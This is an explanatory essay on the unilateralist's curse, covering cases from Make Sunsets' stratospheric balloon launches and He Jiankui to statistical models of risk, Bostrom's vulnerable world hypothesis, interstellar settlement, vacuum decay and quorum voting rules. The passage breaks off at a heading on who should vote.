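The aerosol programme used as an example throughout has real counterparts, though none large enough to affect the climate noticeably. In April 2022, Luke Iseman, an American entrepreneur, launched two balloons from Baja California, Mexico, each carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide. MIT Technology Review's *A startup says it's begun releasing particles into the atmosphere* (2022) reports that he expected them to burst in the stratosphere, but it was unclear whether they had. He later co-founded Make Sunsets, which sells "cooling credits" for its launches.

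No law specifically prohibited the launches, but most researchers had refrained from releasing material in the stratosphere. MIT Technology Review's *The flawed logic of rushing out extreme climate interventions* attributes this restraint largely to public hostility toward earlier proposals. In 2021, for example, the Harvard-led project SCoPEx dropped its plan for a balloon flight in Sweden after opposition from the Indigenous Saami and others. Iseman avoided such opposition before his launches by telling nobody in advance.

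He seems to have acted both from conviction and for money. *Make Sunsets Startup Releases Particles Into The Atmosphere To Change The Climate* quotes him as saying, "It's morally wrong, in my opinion, for us not to be doing this." The Jerusalem Post reports that he calls the launches part business and part provocation. He hoped controversy would advance a field that had avoided even small experiments.

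The cooling was negligible, and any effect would have disappeared within a year or two. By May 2025 the company had reported releasing about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Government Action*. Published estimates suggest that cooling the planet by one degree would take around ten million tonnes a year, about a hundred million times as much.

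The political effects were larger. Daly, in *"Make Sunsets" in Mexico*, writes that the Mexican government responded by announcing plans to ban all solar geoengineering experiments, including research. So a small release that caused no physical harm could still damage the work of scientists who had held back. Iseman's colleagues in the field had warned of this kind of backlash.

American regulators had few rules to enforce. In April 2025 the EPA demanded information from Make Sunsets and began to review whether it had the power to stop the launches. Federal law requires anyone modifying the weather to report it ten days ahead, but the agency that collects the reports does not regulate the activity. Inside Climate News' *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters* reports that the company had launched 147 balloons by then, and that even the largest carried less than two kilograms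 of sulfur dioxide. Iseman said that a flight from San Francisco to New York emits more than six.

The Lion's *'Terrible idea'* (2026) reports that EPA head Lee Zeldin thinks a larger release would be a clearer breach of the Clean Air Act. Florida and Tennessee have banned weather modification. Make Sunsets may run out of money before any regulator stops it. Kloosterman's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026) reported in December that the company had 13 months of cash left.

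Stardust Solutions has far more money but has been in less of a hurry. Two of its three founders are physicists who worked for the Israeli government. Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026) reports that the company has raised $75 million to develop its own reflective particles and the means to spread and monitor them, and expects governments to be its customers. Its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, told Marcus in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* that it would be irresponsible not to prepare the technology now, in case governments need it in a decade.

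Reports conflict over when Stardust would test its particles outdoors. In March 2026, IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) gave a date as early as April. About a week later, Infobae reported that Yedvab had promised no field tests until specific rules existed. The company had not yet revealed what the particles contained. If Yedvab keeps his promise, Stardust is observing a restraint that Make Sunsets ignored. However, the promise is voluntary, and investors who have put in $75 million will eventually want the company to find a customer.

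IO+ describes the Convention on Biological Diversity as imposing a de facto moratorium on large-scale geoengineering, though the treaty does not explicitly forbid small commercial research. Stardust is registered in Delaware, and the United States has never joined the convention. Still, a lone company may be less of a threat than it looks, since a researcher cited in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (November 2026) found that rogue actors are unlikely to seize control of the earth's temperature. A government that bought a finished system from Stardust would be better placed to take control.

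### Sorting the cases by motive

The table groups the lone actors by their apparent main motive. It omits the three moratoria because no researcher is known to have broken them while they were in force.

| Main motive | Case | What complicates the label | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudgment | Rabbits in Australia, 1859 | Austin also wanted the hunting | No |
| Misjudgment | Rotblat's disclosure, 1939 | He judged himself mistaken only later | No |
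| Misjudgment | Horsepox, published 2018 | The funder hoped to sell a vaccine | No |
| Different values | *The Progressive*, 1979 | The staff may also have misjudged the risk | No |
| Different values | Make Sunsets, from 2022 | It sells credits | Yes, at this scale |
| Gain | Rabbit virus in New Zealand, 1997 | The farmers thought the risk small | No |
| Gain | Iron off Haida Gwaii, 2012 | Supporters also wanted to restore the salmon | Mostly, within months |
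| Gain | He Jiankui's edited babies, 2018 | He said he was protecting children from HIV | No |
| Gain | Stardust, not yet deployed | Its founders cite the climate crisis | Nothing to undo yet |

Some cases could easily fit another category. A court decided that He Jiankui acted for fame and profit, but he might have gone ahead without either. Horsepox belongs under gain if the vaccine was mainly a business venture, and under misjudgment if Evans and Lederman sincerely overrated its medical value. Rotblat's category depends on whether we accept his own later opinion. Austin comes closest to the pure model of the curse, though even he expected to enjoy the hunting.

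Nearly all of these people knew other people's views when they acted. The farmers, the magazine, He and Iseman all knew that many informed people objected. In the basic model, actors go wrong because they never learn what the others think, but these actors discounted what they knew.

### What famous cases leave out

Most of these cases are famous because somebody acted, so they are poor evidence of how often restraint fails. Suppose, for illustration, that scientists had 200 opportunities to take a dangerous step over a century and took ten of them. In a list of all ten breaches and the three best-known moratoria that held, the failure rate would be 77 per cent, while the true rate would be 5 per cent.

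Scientists who decide against an experiment rarely publish the decision, and those who keep a discovery secret leave even less evidence. One exception came in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that British and American journals had stopped carrying papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that the physicists who had been writing them were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to say so. The gap was noticeable only because many prominent physicists had stopped publishing at once, whereas a single scientist who abandons a dangerous idea leaves no such gap.

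Some breaches also stay hidden. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly built a huge programme to make them. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Any count of broken restraints is therefore too low by an unknown amount, as is any count of restraints that held.

The cases also lack a record of how many people considered each step and decided against it, which the formula for the curse requires. If fifty laboratories had considered synthesising a relative of smallpox and decided against it, Evans's decision to proceed would look like the result of the most optimistic of fifty-one estimates. If nobody else had considered it, his decision would be one group's judgement, good or bad, and the number of laboratories capable of the work would hardly matter.

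Knowing how a choice turned out can also distort judgements of the choice itself. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember lone actors who succeeded better than those who failed, and leakers such as Daniel Ellsberg get more attention than most graziers. Austin is remembered because his rabbits thrived, while settlers who took a similar gamble but whose rabbits died are forgotten. The outcomes of several recent cases are still unknown. The horsepox method has done no known harm since its publication, but it will remain available to anyone who wants to use it.

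## How the danger grows as capabilities become cheaper

The horsepox synthesis reportedly cost $100,000. Anyone who repeats it will probably pay less, because made-to-order DNA keeps getting cheaper and the published method spares them much of the trial and error. A lower price lets more laboratories act, even though it doesn't make any one of them more reckless, and the number of laboratories able to act is the N in the formula for the curse.

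How fast N, the number of actors able to take a dangerous step, rises depends on how many people already have almost enough money and skill. There are roughly ten times as many companies with at least 100 employees as with at least 1,000. If the means to take the step are distributed similarly, each tenfold fall in its cost lets about ten times as many actors take it.

### How harmful a step must be before nobody takes it

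A group will probably leave an initiative alone only if each member's chance of wrongly favouring it is below about 0.7 divided by the number of members, which is about one in 1,400 for a group of 1,000. If errors follow a normal distribution and value is measured in standard deviations of those errors, five actors will probably all hold back only if the initiative's true value is below about −1.1. The threshold falls to −3.2 for 1,000 actors and −4.8 for a million. An initiative with a true value of −3 would go ahead 0.7 per cent of the time with five actors and 74 per cent of the time with 1,000.

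Going from 1,000 actors to a million shifts the threshold by only 1.6 standard deviations, because very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. Even with a million well-meaning actors, the chance that at least one takes a step worth −6 is only about one in a thousand.

Large errors are probably more common in practice than a normal curve implies. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo in 1954. The scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, give or take 2, and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. If their range marked one standard deviation, the result was 4.5 standard deviations above the forecast, which would happen about once in 300,000 tests if errors followed a normal curve. People who leave something out of a calculation can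 be wrong by almost any amount.

A curve with *fat tails* allows for such mistakes, since very large errors are uncommon but not extremely rare. The table below uses a standard one, Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation. It gives the level of harm, in standard deviations, above which the group will probably leave an initiative undone.

| Actors' errors | 5 actors | 1,000 actors | 1,000,000 actors |
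|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, normal | 1.1 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Independent, fat tails | 0.8 | 6.7 | 67 |
| Normal, half shared | 0.8 | 2.3 | 3.4 |

With fat tails, going from 1,000 actors to a million raises the threshold tenfold, and a million actors would probably include someone who favoured a step as bad as −60. Shared errors reduce the danger. In the last row, half the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of each actor's error comes from a mistake they all share, perhaps because they read the same studies. At the threshold, a thousand such actors are about as dangerous as 60 independent ones.

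The newcomers may also have worse judgment than those who had the capability first. A government that can afford a fleet of aerosol planes can also hire climate scientists, while someone working alone may have nobody to check the calculations. If everyone's errors were typically twice as large, an initiative would have to be twice as harmful before everyone in the group left it alone.

### Risk that builds up over time

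An actor that can take a step this year can usually take it next year as well. The physician Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, gives a formula for the chance that a civilisation survives y years when any of several actors could end it:

C = (1 − P)^(E × y)

E is the number of actors who have the means to cause a disaster, and P is each one's chance of using them in a given year. If 1,000 actors each have a one-in-a-million chance per year, the probability that at least one acts within 1,000 years is 63 per cent. The probability depends on the product of E, P and the number of years, so a million such actors would reach the same figure in a single year. The median time to disaster is about 0.7 / (E × P) years, or roughly 700 years for the thousand actors.

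P covers every reason a weapon might be used, including hatred, greed, incompetence and a faulty safeguard, so unlike the basic model of the curse, the formula doesn't assume good intentions. E counts only actors who can obtain the weapon and deliver it. For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts E at about two (the leaders of the United States and Russia), although many people know roughly how a bomb works.

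To guess how large E, the number of actors, might become in biotechnology, Sotos counted about 180,000 people who had each published at least five papers indexed under "genetic techniques" between 2008 and 2015. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates that if each of them had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ended civilisation, the median survival time would be 3.8 years. With 2,755 actors, it would be 251 years.

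These thought experiments depend on a genetic technique that nobody has yet described, and five published papers don't prove that someone could use it. Nobody has measured P. The formula also assumes that every attempt succeeds, and it ignores near misses, which might frighten people into better precautions.

If E grows by 1 per cent a year, a median survival time of 600 years falls to about 190. Differences between actors also lower the chance of survival, and a single actor who acquires the means intending to use them is enough to end the civilisation. Uncertainty about P, however, makes survival more likely than if P were known to equal its average. For example, if P is known to be one in a million, 1,000 actors have a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 years. If P is instead equally likely to be 1.9 or 0.1 in a million, and is the same for everyone, the average is unchanged but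 the chance rises to 53 per cent.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom asks whether some invention could make destruction so easy that disaster became almost certain. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, or beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and no ball can be put back once it is drawn.

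His main example is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the thought experiment, anyone could make one from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard would be unable to persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would spread the secret.

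If the American government banned nuclear physics, physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. Someone who thought the ban useless might publish the secret out of conviction, an example of the unilateralist's curse, and scientists abroad would discover it independently. Confiscating glass and batteries would come too late to save many cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, governments restore order through constant surveillance and harsh punishment, while in his pessimistic one, societies fight until nobody can build a bomb any more.

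According to the *vulnerable world hypothesis*, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no authority can reliably solve global problems of cooperation, and people have widely varying motives. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

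Only some vulnerabilities depend on many actors. Bostrom also describes worlds in which a few powerful states have strong reasons to strike first, or billions of people each do a little damage, or an experiment has a danger that nobody suspects.

A more destructive weapon can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom expects civilisation would fall within a few years. He calls the people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them greatly the *apocalyptic residual*, and thinks it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people.

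As capabilities become cheaper, malice overtakes error as the main danger. Under the normal model, the chance that at least one of a million honest actors takes a step worth −6 is about 0.1 per cent. If each actor also had a one-in-a-million chance of wanting the disaster, the chance that someone takes the step would be 63 per cent.

Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation if they could, would reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would destroy civilisation in the hands of one such person or only in the hands of thousands. Halving their number prevents disaster only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one, which is unlikely if each order of magnitude is about equally likely.

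Screening people works better early, when a new technology may still require a particular kind of laboratory. Employers could check who works there during the years before ordinary people can use the technology. Bostrom also recommends *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for making bombs easier to build.

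### What language models have changed so far

Language models might make dangerous biology easier by giving beginners expert advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks from viral reverse genetics, the production of a virus from a copy of its genes. The main measure was whether a participant completed the tasks of growing cells, copying DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to language models completed all three, compared with five of the 76 who relied on the internet.

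The trial had only nine successes, too few to rule out either a large benefit or a large handicap from using language models. The language-model group's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Among participants who stayed for the whole study, 80 per cent of those with language models grew cells, against 62 per cent of the others. This is weak evidence of a benefit, since it was the only significant difference among several tasks.

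Language models helped novices much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to them raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the average score rose from 5 to 28 per cent. Answering questions about an experiment is easier than doing it, and in 2025 the models seem to have given novices knowledge but not much skill at the bench. The laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the stronger ones released since.

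Even if language models clearly helped people cause harm, the added risk would be hard to estimate because it depends on how risk is modeled. If they tripled the number of people able to take a harmful step, from 1,000 to 3,000, the threshold in the normal model of honest error would rise only from 3.2 to 3.5 standard deviations. In Sotos's formula, the median time to disaster would fall by two-thirds.

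### Settling the galaxy

If humanity spread to other stars, the number of actors could grow far beyond anything possible on one planet. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone 2025), Jordan Stone, a researcher at Imperial College London, argues that this would be dangerous. He accepts that settling other worlds protects humanity from asteroids and other local disasters, but he thinks some disasters could start in one star system and destroy all the others.

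Messages take years to travel between even neighbouring stars, so no central authority could respond quickly and settlements would probably develop their own values. Every settlement would depend on the restraint of all the others that could cause a galaxy-wide disaster. Stone thinks the most likely motive for causing one is a wish to end suffering throughout the galaxy, which would make the culprit a sincere unilateralist. He argues that, whatever the motive, even a tiny risk per star system would make disaster almost certain over billions of years.

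He gives his own estimates of whether each threat is possible and whether it could end a galactic civilisation if it happened. The last column multiplies the two:

| Threat | Possible | Deadly if it happened | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| War with aliens | 75% | 90% | 68% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | 50% |
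| Strange matter | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Collapse of society or its values | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Changes to the laws of physics | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Contact with other universes | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% | 5% |

Strange matter is a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter on contact. If the threats in the table were independent, the chance that at least one was both possible and deadly would be 99.6 per cent. But most of that comes from self-replicating machines, superintelligence and aliens, which are deadly only if attack beats defence. Without those three, the figure is 74 per cent. Stone calls the numbers guesses and says a conservative estimate for the speculative physics would be nearer 1 per cent than 10.

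Toby Ord, commenting on JordanStone's post, offered a simple model of the trade-off in settling more planets. Suppose that in each century every planet has a 10 per cent chance of destroying its own civilisation and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone's, and that survivors can resettle a dead planet. The risk of losing every civilisation is about 10 per cent per century with one planet and about 1 per cent with two. It is lowest with six planets, at about seven in a million, and then rises, reaching about 63 per cent per century with a million planets.

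Ord also doubts that population matters in the same way as the number of settlements. Good government can keep a star system's safety from depending on its most irresponsible citizen, but the galaxy's safety may still depend on its most irresponsible star system. On this view, N should count independently governed groups. The same reasoning applies on Earth, where a state that controls its laboratories well may count as one actor however many scientists it employs.

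A tiny risk becomes a near certainty over time only if it does not keep falling. Ord points out that humanity could survive indefinitely if it reduced the risk by a constant fraction each century. If the risk were 1 per cent in the first century and halved in each century after that, the total over all future time would be below 2 per cent. But settling other star systems would raise the total risk. If humanity settled 100 billion of them, each would have to be about 100 billion times safer than a lone system to keep the total the same.

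In a follow-up, *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, JordanStone (2026) traces the danger to three conditions. The actors must be powerful enough to cause such a disaster, divergent enough to decide independently, and numerous across space. Removing any one condition would reduce the risk. Limiting the resources each actor may own would make them less powerful, and sending the same AI systems everywhere would make them less divergent. Humanity could also send only machines that gather energy and make no decisions of their own to settle other stars. Stone considers divergence the easiest condition to remove. His estimate of the chance that such threats are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation varies from day to day between 20 and 70 per cent.

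### Vacuum decay

Vacuum decay is the hardest of these threats to defend against. In quantum field theory, the vacuum is a low-energy state of the fields that fill all of space. Ours may be only *metastable*, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill. If a small region dropped to a lower-energy state, the change could spread outward at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

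Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, surveyed 105 physicists and received 20 replies. On average, the respondents gave a 45.6 per cent chance that the vacuum is metastable and, if it is, an 18.8 per cent chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger its decay. Multiplying the two averages gives about 9 per cent. Answers to the second question were sharply split, with eleven of the twenty respondents giving zero and five giving 90 per cent or more.

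Several of those who answered zero argued that the early universe was so hot that the decay would already have happened if anything could cause it. Those at the other extreme thought that a determined civilisation could eventually do anything the laws of physics allow. The survey's low response rate may have skewed the results. Some physicists declined because they feared journalists would present current experiments as dangerous, and others may have lowered their answers for the same reason.

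In the table of threats, Stone entered 50 per cent for vacuum decay. Lukas Finnveden objected in a comment on the 2025 post that this was roughly the survey's probability that decay is possible, and that its probability that anyone could cause it was much lower. Stone replied that anything physics permits would be possible with advanced enough technology. Finnveden answered that physics can describe a black hole of 10^100 kilograms, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms.

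The LessWrong post *Destroying the universe* puts the chance that we live in a metastable vacuum at about 90 per cent, but the chance that anyone could deliberately trigger its decay at only about 25 per cent. The 25 per cent combines a 10 per cent chance of doing it through the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, with a 16 per cent chance of doing it through quantum gravity effects. The 16 per cent is an 80 per cent chance that the vacuum is unstable in that way times a 20 per cent chance that someone could exploit that instability.

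The Higgs route to vacuum decay requires less than a kilojoule of energy, about enough to warm a cup of water by one degree. The hard part is making a huge number of Higgs bosons converge on a tiny region in one precisely shaped wave, since ordinary particle collisions produce mostly debris. Another possible route uses microscopic black holes, but physicists disagree about whether these would trigger decay, and making them by collision might require engineering on the scale of a galaxy.

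Neither route is a concern for existing laboratories. Cosmic rays have struck the earth throughout its history with collision energies up to about 50 times those of the Large Hadron Collider, without harm. But they provide little evidence about the carefully arranged collisions of many particles that an advanced civilisation might attempt. If triggering decay takes a galaxy's resources, few actors will ever be able to do it, and settling more star systems will matter less than Stone fears, but if some method takes fewer resources, all of his conditions could be met.

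### Reasons the danger might not keep growing

Stone considers moral convergence one of the best reasons to be less worried. If advanced civilisations tend to reach the same moral conclusions, or use similar AI systems, few will want to risk destroying everything, even if they agree on little else. But one exception would be enough, and convergence does little to prevent accidents. Ord notes that even if all the settlements shared goals, the accident risk from each would still add up.

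Defence may also improve faster than attack. In 2025 Stone thought that attack would eventually win because a self-replicating probe could study any defence and redesign itself. Finnveden replied that destroying something distant requires concentrating energy on a tiny target that can move unpredictably before the beam or projectile arrives. He put the chance that attack has the advantage below one half. By 2026, Stone also leaned towards defence. If they are right, self-replicating machines and hostile civilisations are much less dangerous than Stone's table suggests, but vacuum decay is still as dangerous because no shield would stop it.

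Distance may protect some settlements. Jelle Donders, another commenter, suggested that probes leaving in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light would move out of each other's reach. Dan Keys corrected this using special relativity. Two probes that each leave at 70 per cent of the speed of light separate at about 94 per cent of it, not 140 per cent, so a signal or a disaster can still pass from one to the other. Only the expansion of the universe can carry them out of each other's reach, and that takes billions of years.

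*Destroying the universe* models the race between settlers and bubbles of decaying vacuum. Settlers at the frontier can survive if they travel close enough to the speed of light, because a bubble that starts behind them never catches up. If they are slower, or if a disaster starts soon after each galaxy is settled, the bubbles overtake nearly all of them. Distance therefore protects part of a civilisation at best, and people who stay on one planet cannot rely on it.

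Advanced technology should also make protection and verification cheaper. Finnveden expects very capable AI to arrive well before large-scale space settlement, leaving time to find solutions such as AI monitors that travel with the settlers. Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone on earth with wearable cameras and automatic analysis would cost less than 1 per cent of world output, if it cost about $140 per person a year. He acknowledges that such a system has serious drawbacks but says almost nothing about them.

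Monitoring has to improve as the number of actors grows. A system that stops 99.9 per cent of attempts cuts the risk a thousandfold, but a thousandfold rise in the number of people able to try would cancel the gain. The system also has to be in place beforehand. Bostrom warns that if somebody suddenly discovered an easy way to cause mass destruction, it might be too late to start building one.

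## Deference, voting and the principle of conformity

Monitoring can stop people who would otherwise take a dangerous step, but people acting for the common good could also stop themselves. Under the *principle of conformity* that Bostrom and colleagues propose, such people in a unilateralist situation should reduce their likelihood of "unilaterally undertaking or spoiling the initiative" by enough to lift the curse. A policy lifts the curse if, were everyone in such situations to follow it, one could expect in advance that the curse would cause neither too many initiatives nor too few.

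A policy can meet this standard and still produce many mistakes. If twenty nations let one of them decide about the aerosols, the curse is gone because the other nineteen no longer add to the risk, but the chosen nation can still misjudge the programme. The principle also covers vetoes. A permanent member of the Security Council that opposes a resolution because it thinks the resolution would harm the world should be slower to block it if no other member is opposed.

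Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to comply with the principle of conformity. Actors can pool what they know, adjust their own beliefs, or keep their own opinions but defer to others when deciding how to act.

### Pooling information

If five nations' estimates have independent errors of the same typical size, the best joint estimate is their average, as Bostrom and colleagues note in the draft. Each nation's error has a standard deviation of 1, so the error of the average has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45. An aerosol programme with a true value of −1 would then look beneficial only if the average were more than 1 too high. That is about 2.2 standard deviations, which happens about 1.3 per cent of the time.

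Pooling also accounts for how strongly each nation holds its view. Suppose three nations estimate the programme's value at +0.2 and two estimate it at −1.5. A majority is in favour, but the average is −0.48, so a nation that saw all five estimates would hold back.

Bostrom and colleagues see several obstacles to resolving the matter through discussion. Talking takes time and money, and the actors may not know who the others are. The information they would need to share may itself be what nobody should release. Even after a full briefing and a long discussion, people often still disagree about whether a project is worthwhile.

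### Adjusting one's belief

An actor that cannot talk to the others can still ask what it would believe if its choice were decisive, and set a higher bar for acting. An actor that knows most of the others disagree could go further and adopt their opinion. Pettit (2006), in *When to Defer to Majority Testimony — and When Not*, thinks this is sensible only for some beliefs. If most bystanders, all as well placed as you, say that a car went through on green, you should give up your memory of a red light, since little else you believe depends on it. Deferring makes less sense for an opinion about abortion or the origin of life, which is tied to many of your other beliefs.

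A majority's views can contradict each other even when each member's views are consistent. Suppose three nations consider whether the aerosols would reduce deaths from heat and whether the rains would continue. Nation A expects fewer deaths but failed rains, nation C expects good rains but no fewer deaths, and nation B expects both fewer deaths and good rains. Two of the three accept each claim, but two of the three reject the combination. A nation that copied the majority on every question would believe both claims and deny that both were true. If it changed only one belief, that belief would conflict with the others. If it then adjusted the others to match, the result would depend on which belief it changed first.

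Deferring only to large majorities is safer. If 70 per cent of a group accept each of two claims, at least 40 per cent accept both, so at most 60 per cent reject the combination. A nation that defers only to majorities of 70 per cent therefore stays consistent. With a threshold of 60 per cent it might not, since as few as 20 per cent might accept both claims, leaving 80 per cent who reject the combination.

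Pettit considers only whether a person holds a belief, not how confident they are. His argument is therefore weak against a nation that lowers its estimate somewhat because others are more pessimistic. It matters more for voting. If the three nations voted on the two claims separately, both would pass and they would release the aerosols. If they voted on the release itself, it would fail by two votes to one. Someone has to decide beforehand which question to vote on. For an irreversible step, voting on the step itself is usually safer, because each supporter must then accept the whole case for it.

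### Deferring in action

Bostrom and colleagues call their third approach moral deference, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". A nation may keep believing that the aerosols would help, as long as it doesn't release them when the group is opposed.

Deferring to the group can seem to mean doing what one thinks is wrong. In the draft, Bostrom and colleagues compare such deference with the philosopher Joseph Raz's justification of legal authority. On Raz's account, a person should accept an authority if they are more likely to do what they have reason to do by following its directives than by following their own judgement. Suppose a nation judges initiatives worth +1 or −1 correctly 84 per cent of the time, and belongs to a group of five whose majority is right 97 per cent of the time. The nation does better by following the vote, even when it still thinks the vote mistaken.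 Keeping its own view also helps the group, because members who had all adopted the majority's opinion would bring less independent information to the next vote.

The simplest norm of this kind is deliberately arbitrary. Only the tallest person able to take the step may take it, and they do so if they think it is worthwhile. Bostrom and colleagues expect few people to accept this norm, and it gives no protection against the tallest person's own biases. It also works only if the members know who is tallest.

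A more acceptable norm is to defer to existing laws and customs, provided that the curse would disappear if everyone did. In 2001 researchers reported that an altered mousepox virus had overcome the resistance of some mice, and in 2002 another team published a way to make poliovirus without a natural template. A group of scientific journals then agreed to screen papers for information especially easy to misuse. The agreement had no legal force, but it moved the decision to publish away from the individual author.

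How far to trust existing institutions depends on what they were built to handle. Armstrong mentions the argument, associated with the eighteenth-century statesman Edmund Burke, that traditions contain collective wisdom. Even without accepting it, he says, one can see that institutions adapt to past problems and may be useless against new ones. Governments in the 1920s were in no position to regulate pollution, and lead in petrol did disastrous harm. Armstrong thinks the designer of leaded petrol should have taken much more care, because nobody else would catch a mistake. He makes a similar point about large technology companies, which can release a product to so many people at once that regulators may be unable to withdraw it if it is popular but harmful. A small company can rely more on regulators to correct its mistakes later.

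Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors promote a majority vote among those able to take the step when no suitable institution exists, abide by the result and encourage others to do the same. A majority favours a step exactly when the median estimate of its value is above zero, so one wildly optimistic member cannot decide the outcome alone. The scientists who paused recombinant DNA research until they could meet at Asilomar also created a new procedure, though they proceeded by consensus rather than majority vote.

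When a vote is impossible, an actor can imagine one and go ahead only if it thinks a majority would approve. With accurate predictions, this gives the same result as a real vote. Bostrom and colleagues think this method would help somewhat even with inaccurate predictions, as long as the most optimistic actors realise they are unusually optimistic.

That proviso is essential. In their model where good and bad initiatives are equally common, suppose a nation knows nothing about the others' views except what its own estimate suggests. If that estimate is favourable, its best guess is that the programme is good and that the others have probably reached the same conclusion, so it will always predict a majority in favour. Imagining a vote then doesn't change its decision. The exercise helps only a nation with separate evidence of what others think, such as their public statements. He Jiankui had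 such evidence, and an honest prediction would probably have stopped him.

### Seven rules for five actors

A *quorum rule*, or k-of-n rule, lets an initiative go ahead only if at least k of n named parties approve. The table gives the results for five actors whose errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. It covers two initiatives, one with a true value of −1 and the other with a true value of +1.

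| Rule | Bad step goes ahead | Good step fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act (1 of 5) | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Two must approve | 18.1% | 0.3% |
| One named member decides | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Majority (3 of 5) | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Four must approve | 0.3% | 18.1% |
| All must approve | 0.01% | 57.8% |
| All act on the pooled estimate | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Each additional approval required, from one to five, prevents some bad steps but also blocks some good ones. Letting one named member decide removes the curse but ignores the other four members' opinions. Requiring approval from any two members prevents the bad step about as often as letting one named member decide, and it rarely blocks the good one.

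Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out which quorum is best. In a group of five, raising the quorum from three to four makes a difference only when exactly three members approve. That happens with 15.0 per cent of good steps and 2.8 per cent of bad ones, a ratio of 5.3 to 1. If good and bad steps are equally common, requiring a fourth approval is therefore worthwhile only if the harm of a bad step is more than 5.3 times the benefit of a good one. Exactly four members approve 39.7 per cent of good steps and 0.27 per cent of bad ones, so requiring unanimity is worthwhile only if the harm is more than about 149 times the benefit. If the harm is more than roughly 4,200 times the benefit, the group should not act even if all five approve.

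The frequency of bad steps affects the best voting rule in the same way as their harm. If bad steps were ten times as common as good ones and did equal damage, four approvals would be the best rule. Sah and Stiglitz also found that better judgement can reduce the need for a strict quorum. If each member were right 95 per cent of the time instead of 84, a simple majority would again be best at that ratio.

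These figures are based on the assumption that each member is equally good at recognising a mildly harmful step and a catastrophic one. But in the basic model, it is rare for even one of five honest actors to support a disastrous step, so the voting rule hardly matters. Strict quorums make most sense where a step could be catastrophic for reasons that are easy to overlook, as with a new pathogen.

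The quorum also has to grow with the group. Requiring two approvals instead of one cuts the risk from 57.8 to 18.1 per cent with five actors, but only from 96.8 to 84.9 per cent with twenty. A group of twenty that required a majority of eleven would approve the bad step less than once in ten thousand cases. Sah and Stiglitz show that the best quorum rises more slowly than the membership, by about one approval for every two new members when the two kinds of error are equally likely.

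They also count how many reviews are needed. If all five must approve, members can review the step in turn and stop at the first refusal. With the probabilities above, the bad step then takes an average of 1.2 reviews and the good one 3.6, instead of five each. The drawback is delay, which is longest for steps that everyone approves.

Voting is less reliable when members tend to make the same mistakes. If half the variance of each error came from a mistake common to all five, a majority would approve the bad step 10.6 per cent of the time instead of 3.1, and pooling would do little better at 9.8. *The Unilateralist’s Curse Is Mostly Good* gives an extreme example where 90 per cent of a population take their opinion on some topic from one guru, so his opinion wins every vote. The other 10 per cent follow many different teachers and agree that he is wrong, and their agreement may well be better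 evidence than the majority's.

### Who should vote

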